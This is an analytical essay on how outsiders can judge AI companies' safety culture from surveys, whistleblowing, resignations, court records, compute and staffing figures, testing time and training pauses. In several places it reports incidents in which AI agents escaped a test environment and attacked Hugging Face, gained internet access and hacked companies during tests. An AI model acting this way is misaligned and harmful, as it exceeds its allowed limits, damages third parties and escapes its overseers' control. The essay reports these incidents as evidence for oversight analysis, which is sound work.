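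The reasons people gave for staying silent are more plausible than the total, since fear for one's reputation and equity fits what is known about these jobs. But respondents could evidently give more than one reason or differ in their reasons, and neither percentage shows how often people stayed silent about a serious problem.

### How wording changes reported concern

The same people can appear very worried about a risk or hardly worried at all, depending on the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people whose AI papers it had found in an online archive. The team analysed answers from 4,260 of them and believes this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number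 who started the survey, but the analysed answers came from only 4.3% of those invited.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% of the researchers selected misinformation from a list of possible harms, and 65% selected the use of personal data without consent. The researchers were also given an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy. The list reminded people of harms and let them choose several, while the open-ended question required them to name their single greatest worry without prompts. Neither set of figures is wrong, but quoting only one could make misinformation look like either a widespread concern or a minority one.

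The most widely discussed result is that only 3.4% of the written answers mentioned existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says most respondents were "not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios". That fairly describes what people wrote first, but it does not show that the other 96.6% were unconcerned. A researcher who feared both mass unemployment and extinction, but wrote only about unemployment, would not be counted in the 3.4%.

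The figure also depends on the team's categories, which separate existential risk from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together, these five categories could account for up to 12% of answers, more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. Coders could assign each answer up to three categories, so the total would be lower if some answers fell into several of the five. The team did combine four categories about how people use AI, such as misuse and overuse, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one.

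A 2023 survey asked AI researchers directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey, arguing that such questions treat respondents as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. Naming extinction also brings it to mind for people who would not have raised it. But the open question can miss a risk that someone considers unlikely yet serious enough to prepare for. For example, a person could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as their main worry.

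The UCL survey does not measure safety culture at AI companies. It did not focus on how respondents' own employers handle safety, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so Responsible AI UK's description of them as "the people building it" is rather loose. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none of them named environmental damage as their main worry, compared with 2% of those in universities and research organisations. These differences might reflect loyalty to an employer or who chooses to work in a firm. The answers date from 2024, and the same people might reply differently now because AI has advanced so much.

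Staff surveys should keep their wording fixed so that results can be compared across companies and years. If one company asks employees to tick every safety problem they have noticed and another asks them to name the single worst one, the first will appear to have far more problems. Switching formats between years would distort a single company's results in the same way. Using both formats in every survey would be better, because the list shows how many people have noticed each problem and the open question can reveal problems that managers did not think to list.

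### Companies' own surveys and the European code

An AI company can survey its staff far more easily than an outsider can, because it knows who they all are and can give them time to answer. Google and Meta have run general staff surveys for years, and some results have leaked to the press, but those surveys mostly cover topics such as pay, management and confidence in leaders. No AI company appears to publish regular results from a staff survey about safety culture, though some may run such surveys privately.

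The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages companies to survey their staff. Its chapter on safety and security gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys finding that staff feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know which channels to use and understand the company's safety framework. "Systemic risks" is the code's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

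The code gives surveys only as an example, so a company can follow it without running one. The measure does not specify who should collect the answers, how many staff must reply or what score is good enough, and it does not require the company to publish the results. A company could therefore survey its staff through its own personnel software, get replies from a third of them and still report that its staff feel comfortable.

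The three findings in the code's example also differ in how easy they are to fake. A survey can test whether staff know the reporting channels and understand the framework by asking questions with right answers, such as "Who can you contact if your manager dismisses a safety concern?" Employees who want to flatter the company still have to know the answer. Comfort is harder to test because fear can distort the answers, so hard garbling or an outside collector would help most there. A company can also compare the answers with its reporting records. If 90% of staff say they would feel comfortable raising a concern but nobody has raised one in two years, there is reason to doubt the 90% figure.

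A company-wide average can hide fear in the teams that matter most. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 100 of whom test models for dangerous capabilities. If 60 of the testers and 5% of everyone else are afraid to raise concerns, a survey would still show that 93% of staff are comfortable raising them. The code's example refers to staff in general, so the company could cite this result as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

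Publishing the results would help outsiders only if the company could not choose which ones to release. A company that publishes good scores and keeps bad ones private will always appear to have a good safety culture. A company could prevent this by announcing the questions and the publication date before the survey, then releasing the response rate and the results for large teams even if they are bad. Results for small teams, which are harder to keep anonymous, could go to an outside assessor instead.

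## Resignations, internal reports and testimony as evidence

An employee can fill in a survey in a few minutes and give flattering answers without losing anything. Some insiders risk or give up more by reporting a colleague, resigning, giving up money to keep the right to criticise, or testifying under oath. Such acts are harder to fake than a survey answer, but they are rare, and outsiders hear about only some of them.

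### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Its members can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. Voice also works better when managers believe that the people complaining could leave. But those who care most about quality are often the first to go. The organisation then loses its best critics, and its staff survey results can improve because those critics no longer take part.

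Hirschman treated organisations whose failings harm everyone as a special case. A researcher who believes that an AI company endangers the public is still exposed to that danger after resigning, unlike a driver who escapes a bad make of car by no longer buying it. The researcher may stay to limit the damage, or resign publicly and campaign from outside, so staying is weak evidence that someone is content.

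What an insider gives up or risks helps to show whether they mean what they say. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. According to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, this put at risk about $2 million of vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would risk that much for a belief they did not hold, but a sincere person can still misjudge a company. Some insiders also have less to lose. For example, a researcher who already has a job offer from a rival gives up much less by resigning.

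### Why more reports can be good news

A company whose staff report few safety problems may have few problems, or staff who keep quiet about them. Edmondson (1996) encountered this difficulty in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of eight nursing units at two hospitals. Over six months, investigators counted medication errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff. Nurses also filled in a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork.

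Edmondson expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but more were detected in them. Detected errors varied roughly tenfold between units. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. Units where people talked openly about mistakes tended to have more detected errors. Most likely, nurses in well-led units hid fewer mistakes rather than making more. However, the study covered only eight units, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.71 to pass the usual significance test. The true number of errors was also unknown.

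In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stubben and Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of listed American companies had made through one provider's hotlines and websites. Companies whose staff used the system more heavily later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In a 2018 summary of an earlier version, an increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. The reports may not have prevented the lawsuits, because well-run companies may be better both at promoting a hotline and at staying out of court. Many hotline reports also concern pay or harassment, and a lawsuit is a very different outcome from an AI catastrophe. Still, the result is evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company.

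A count of reports mixes three quantities:

reports = problems × share that staff notice × share of those that staff report

Suppose company A has 100 problems, and its staff notice 80% of them and report 75% of what they notice, so it receives 60 reports. Company B has 200 problems, and its staff notice 50% of them and report 20% of what they notice. It receives only 20 reports, a third as many as company A, even though it has twice as many problems.

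Readers can interpret a company's count of internal reports only if the company also publishes an estimate of how many problems go unreported. It could estimate this from problems that auditors or automated monitoring found independently. If auditors find 40 problems and staff had already reported 10 of them, staff report about 25% of problems. If staff made 50 valid reports in total, the company had roughly 200 problems. This method assumes that auditors and staff don't tend to notice the same problems. If both mainly notice the obvious ones, the true total is higher than the estimate.

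Readers would also need the number of staff who could report, the subject and severity of the reports, the share that investigators upheld, and what changed as a result. The company should say what share of those who reported left within a year, compared with their colleagues. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies to have published its whistleblowing policy, and none had published the outcomes of reports.

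Internal reports matter partly because they usually come before external ones. About three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had first raised the matter inside their organisation. AIWI found the same in all six named technology cases it documented. An internal channel has therefore often already failed by the time outsiders hear from an insider.

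### Exit terms and the value of silence

Kokotajlo's refusal exposed terms that had covered many others. AIWI, relying on a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that more than 500 former OpenAI employees were bound for life and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI abandoned the terms in May 2024 after press coverage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he had not known about them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, though the threat of losing it could still have kept people quiet.

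Such exit terms mainly make silence much weaker evidence. Suppose that 5% of people leaving a safety-first company would publicly criticise its safety if they were free to, that 40% of those leaving another company would, and that exit terms reduce these figures to 0.5% and 4%. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of the company being safety-first, assuming leavers decide independently.

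| What outsiders observe | Leavers free to speak | Leavers under exit terms |
|---|---|---|
| One leaver criticises the company | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Ten leavers in a row stay silent | 99 | 1.4 |

If ten employees left a company without criticizing it, their silence would be strong evidence that the company is careful, provided they were free to speak. When exit terms restrict criticism, silence is almost no evidence, though a single critic still counts as much as before. OpenAI used such terms before May 2024, so its good reputation among former employees at that time deserved very little weight.

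In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the signers objected that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Six of the 13, all current or former OpenAI staff, signed anonymously. Their decision to withhold their names is modest evidence that the fear of retaliation described in the letter was real, whether or not it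 was justified.

### Departures need a base rate

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, left the company in May 2024. Leike said OpenAI had prioritized "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune (2024) found it hard to imagine that the tone Altman set had nothing to do with the departures, but conceded that his direct involvement was unclear.

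That August, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. Whether that loss is unusual depends on how many other people were leaving. If 20% of OpenAI's other staff had left in the same period, the chance of losing 14 or more of the 30 by luck alone would be about 0.1%. If 35% had left, it would be about 13%. Even the 0.1% result would show only that something other than luck had caused safety staff to leave, and colleagues often follow a respected leader who leaves. A fair test would compare safety staff with other researchers of similar seniority, both at OpenAI and at other AI companies, but no company publishes the necessary figures.

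People also leave for different reasons. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a competitor. Both men had something to gain elsewhere, though that does not show their concerns were insincere. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 to publish more freely. His departure was apparently friendly, and OpenAI offered to support his work.

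The press tends to treat such departures as a single story. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, and presented ethical concerns as what the departures had in common, even though the reasons differed. KFGO reported that one OpenAI researcher quit over the risk that advertising in ChatGPT would manipulate users. That is a serious objection, but it is little evidence of how the company would handle a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

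A resignation is more useful as evidence when the person gives particulars. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks no longer works as AI grows more capable. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) has the fullest account, which it takes from TechCrunch. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of flying aeroplanes safely or running nuclear reactors. He considered staying to fight for changes, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance.

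The remark about colleagues, which OpenAI could refute from its hiring records, is more useful evidence than the verdict that the culture is "broken". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not address the remark in the statement that Bot Mutiny quotes. Pusateri said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it is strengthening security, monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted people to notice the essay, as would anyone who left a company in order to change it.

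### When a company dismisses its critics

Two days before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, quoted in the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

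OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The company also denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns, according to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR.

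In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers deny leaking to the press. They write that Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. They also write that Wang still had access to an executive's email because the IT department had not removed it as she had asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

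Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in their own account being believed. The two sides could both be partly right, since a company can have a genuine rule and enforce it only against people it finds awkward. The most helpful evidence would be the written rules in force at the time and what happened to other employees who broke them.

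Whoever is right, colleagues who cannot tell what the offence was are safest avoiding anything that resembles it, including frank conversations with outside evaluators. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later he was out of a job. If OpenAI employees have posted less since then, they are not necessarily more satisfied.

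OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but acknowledge that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

### Letters and campaigns by current staff

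Employees who criticise their company risk losing jobs that leavers have already given up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who stayed, publicly agreed. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at under 10% over the next decade and said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

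This exchange is evidence that some informed insiders are worried and that they feel able to say so, since employees who contradict their employer in public presumably expect to keep their jobs. Only the worry counts against Anthropic. The exchange may make the company look worse than one whose staff say nothing, but Edmondson's hospital research is a reason to be cautious about that comparison.

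Large petitions are harder to interpret. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter urging the American government to regulate AI and slow its development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them. At a company with 5,000 staff, that would be about 8%. The rest may have disagreed, not seen the letter or preferred not to sign. The letter also asked for government action, which someone can support while thinking well of their own employer. Signing became an even weaker signal once executives took up the cause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Altman supported the call.

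Management's response to a campaign may be more informative than the number of signatures. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers also claim part of the credit for OpenAI's support of AI bills in Illinois and California. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal debate was good but that the company's policy positions followed from what it saw in its own technology. Executives also faced a political backlash, so staff pressure may have mattered less than the researchers think.

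The researchers have influence partly because they can leave, as Hirschman would have predicted. Companies cannot easily replace them, and pay for the most elite has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Their success is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would listen to a junior tester with the same objection.

### What unnamed sources can establish

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. The report, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its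 releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

These accounts, like Gladstone AI's interviews for the State Department, show that the concern exists but not how common it is. If the two companies have 10,000 employees between them and only 2% are alarmed, a reporter still has 200 potential sources.

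Leak counts are an unreliable way to compare companies. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which 16 were anonymous disclosures to journalists. Six of the 16 involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. These counts depend on each company's problems, its size, how many reporters cover it and which cases AIWI selected. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts.

Specific claims are more useful as evidence than complaints that executives are "out of touch", which no record could settle. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. An auditor with access to dated test records could confirm or refute both claims.

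Companies can also make leaking riskier. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages, documents and email to identify who had access to the leaked information. If leaks then become rarer, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has fewer problems or its staff are more afraid to leak.

### Testimony and documents from court

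Lawsuits can produce evidence that no employee volunteered. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI and its leaders for allegedly abandoning the company's non-profit mission. The court files in *Musk v. OpenAI* include private messages, notes and sworn testimony.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written for OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying to executives and setting them against one another. Under questioning, Sutskever acknowledged that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. An anonymous article would probably have presented the accusations without that admission. Cross-examination is valuable here because it tests the basis for a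 witness's claims as well as whether the witness believes them.

Private notes are useful because they aren't written for reporters or surveys, so the usual reasons for giving a flattering answer hardly apply. In notes from 2017 that became public in January 2026, Brockman worried that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the non-profit and then switch to a for-profit structure months later. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had taken passages out of context. Lawyers do select what helps their client, but the other side can put the missing context before the court.

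The case concerned promises about OpenAI's non-profit purpose, so no verdict could establish how the company treats risk. The documents are also old, and executives who have seen their notes read out in court may write fewer of them. Some important matters are never written down. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the independent inquiry into the allegations behind Altman's dismissal ended without a written report.

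### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower protections specific to AI. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who disclose a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali and colleagues object that the threshold for such a risk, more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, is too high. If an employee feared that a model would help criminals empty a few thousand bank accounts, the harm would probably fall below that threshold.

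The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most product engineers. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or act. A researcher who warned a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR about a dangerous model could not rely on these provisions, even if the warning was correct.

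If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This could force a company to produce in court the kind of evidence that outsiders lack in the OpenAI cases. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would also protect disclosures of substantial and specific dangers that are not catastrophic.

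SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and inform directors every quarter, so a board will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about a concern. The public will learn much less. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of the disclosures received from employees, but it will be anonymised and will pool the companies. Readers will not be able to tell which company had the most reports or whether having the most was a good sign.

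## What spending, staffing and release decisions show

An AI company's spending, hiring and timing of model releases also reveal something about its priorities. These decisions require money or time, so they are harder to fake than a pledge. They can still mislead, because a company may have commercial or legal reasons to act as a careful company would.

### When a choice reveals a priority

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 as a way to study shoppers without asking about their tastes. A shopper who buys basket A reveals a preference for it over basket B if

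cost of B ≤ cost of A, at the prices on the day

A company that postpones training because its chips have not arrived has not chosen caution over speed, just as a shopper who buys A because they cannot afford B has not shown that they prefer A.

Several choices together can show roughly how much a company will pay for safety. Suppose a company accepts a three-week testing delay that costs it $50 million but refuses a similar delay that would cost $400 million. It values three weeks of testing at somewhere between those two amounts. A competitor that refuses even the $50 million delay values the same testing at less than $50 million.

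Michael Spence, another economist, asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can recognise able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. A degree can help even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it less costly to obtain. For AI companies, an act separates the careful from the rest when

net cost to a safety-first company < reward for the act < net cost to any other company

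Even a costly delay is weak evidence that a company values safety if the goodwill it earns is worth more than the lost sales. Suppose a delay costs $100 million in sales. A safety-first company thinks the extra safety is worth $80 million, so its net cost is $20 million. A company that places no value on safety bears the full $100 million. If the delay also earns $60 million worth of goodwill from customers, recruits and regulators, only the safety-first company will delay. If the goodwill is worth $120 million, perhaps because Congress is debating a strict law, both will delay, and outsiders can't tell from the delay which one values safety.

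These ideas lead to three questions about any indicator:

- What did the company give up, and did it have a real alternative?
- Would a company that cared less about safety have done the same?
- What other motive could explain the decision?

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that a less careful company would have made the same decision. Listing motives other than safety helps to estimate that probability, because a less careful company would have those motives too.

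### How much computing power goes to safety

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power ("compute") the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to the post that explains its method, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

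The alternative was real, since Anthropic could have used the same chips to make its models more capable. But the estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. Without a figure compiled in the same way at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, nobody can say whether 6% is high. (OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute was a promise, not a record of use.)

The share of compute a company reports as safety can depend more on how it defines safety than on its priorities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish audited breakdowns of their compute. In its made-up example, a company uses 64% for research that improves capability, 4% for research that hardly does, 4% for classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse, and most of the rest for serving customers. The table shows what this company could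 report as its safety share, counting all the research that hardly improves capability as safety. The last row also assumes that an eighth of the capability research makes models safer.

| What the company counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research and classifier compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research that hardly improves capability | 4% | 6% |
| That research, plus misuse classifiers | 8% | 11% |
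| Both, plus research that improves safety and capability | 16% | 22% |

The company could therefore report anything from 4% to 22% without changing how it uses its chips. Work that improves both safety and capability is the hardest to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company with no interest in safety would do some of it anyway.

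Dean and Larsen count all such mixed work as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research. That makes sense for their purpose of slowing AI development. As a measure of safety culture, though, the strict rule would give a poor score to a company whose best safety ideas also improve its products. Publishing both a strict and a broad figure would be fairer. Dean and Larsen also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, so that readers can judge the labels themselves.

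Auditing may not be precise enough for this use. Dean and Larsen think robust audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error is small enough to check whether capability research has fallen from 64% to 20%, but it is larger than the entire 4% in the first row of the table.

The share of spending that goes to safety can also fall while the amount grows. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the quarter's spending went to research, and 6% of that half went to safety, safety would receive about $300 million, more than two thirds of the total for 2023. The share is better evidence of the company's priorities than of how much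 safety work it can do, which the amount measures better.

A company can get more compute for safety by taking it from customers, which reduces revenue, or from capability research, which slows the company in the race. Taking it from research does not always improve safety more than taking it from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers that chance to 51%, within a percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they are a reason not to assume that a company is avoiding sacrifices for safety just because it leaves its research budget alone.

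### What a securities filing adds

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives more detail on who could defend safety spending if shareholders objected. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who dislike a delayed release can sell their shares, but they cannot easily force the company to change course.

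In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. But investors, the filing's audience, can sue over misleading statements, so the company's lawyers had reason to avoid bold commitments. The cautious wording is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, as is the enthusiastic wording of a safety pledge.

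### Staff and publications

Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that build new models to alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and other safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Moving experienced engineers is usually a stronger sign of commitment to safety than hiring new safety staff, because the company gives up their work on its next product. Anthropic may have given up less than usual here, because some of the engineers worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and the company had just postponed the pretraining of its next model. The number of transferred employees still in their new jobs a few months after pretraining begins will be better evidence of that commitment than the move itself.

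Headcounts are as easy to inflate as compute shares. Suppose a company of 3,000 people has 90 safety researchers, 210 content moderators and fraud investigators, and 300 engineers who make its products more reliable. It can truthfully put its safety staff at 3%, 10% or 20%, depending on which of these groups it counts. Having no safety team at all is harder to explain away. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

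Publications are the easiest of these resources for outsiders to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities, or about 12%. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, had earlier estimated that about 2% of all AI research was on safety. The two figures cover different fields and periods, and "reliability" includes much work that a stricter definition of safety would exclude.

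The safety share of a company's papers can rise because the company has become more secretive. A company that publishes 100 papers on capability and 20 on safety has a safety share of 17%. If it keeps 80 of the capability papers secret from competitors, the share rises to 50%, even though its researchers are doing the same work. Publishing also attracts recruits and good press, so a company has reason to publish safety research whether or not its product teams use the results.

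### Time for testing

When a company decides how long to test a model before releasing it, safety competes directly with speed. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported insiders' claims that OpenAI had cut its evaluations from months to days. In the same article, someone who had tested GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. If so, a test lasting a few days could have missed them.

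The number of days spent on testing can also mislead. Fifty testers do more work in ten days than five do in two months (500 person-days compared with about 300). AI systems can now run many tests themselves, which further reduces the days needed. Some faults still take weeks to find, however many testers there are, because testers have to build on earlier discoveries. A useful record would include the number of testers, whether they had the final version of the model, and whether any launch date moved because of what they found.

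Measurement should also start before the public release, because employees use new models first. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that models used inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring applied to public versions. Removing safeguards is not careless in itself, because testers sometimes need to do it to find out what a model can do. But the model then has to be securely contained, and both companies failed to do that in these cases.

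*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company now waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. If a company builds a new model every three months, this rule rules out each model's most valuable internal use for about 15% of its time as the newest model. That is a substantial sacrifice for a company whose models do a growing share of its research, and a less careful company would be reluctant to make it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether staff follow the rule.

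The date of a model's safety report is public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing the model and its tests, about three weeks later. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, the gap was about six weeks. When a report is late, millions of people may use the model before anyone outside the company can examine the test results, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. Publishing on time lost most of its value as evidence in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a report no later than the release. A careless company that complies with the law will also publish on time. Publishing a report two weeks before a release, when critics could still influence the decision, would go beyond what the law requires.

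### Pauses

On 18 August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour). Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that some business customers lost access in the middle of their work. That would make the pause more expensive, but the report comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company began a broader pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

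OpenAI's decision to pause during a close race is weak evidence that it puts safety first. It may have paused because it could not be sure its models were under control, but a company indifferent to public safety would also want to stop a model that was escaping onto the internet. Victims could sue, prosecutors could investigate, and the next escape could expose the company's own secrets. Suppose that 95% of safety-first companies and 70% of others would pause after such an incident. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, which raises a 50% probability that the company puts safety first to 58%. OpenAI's later decision to run its frontier training without live internet access may be better evidence, since it continues to constrain the company's work long after press coverage has faded.

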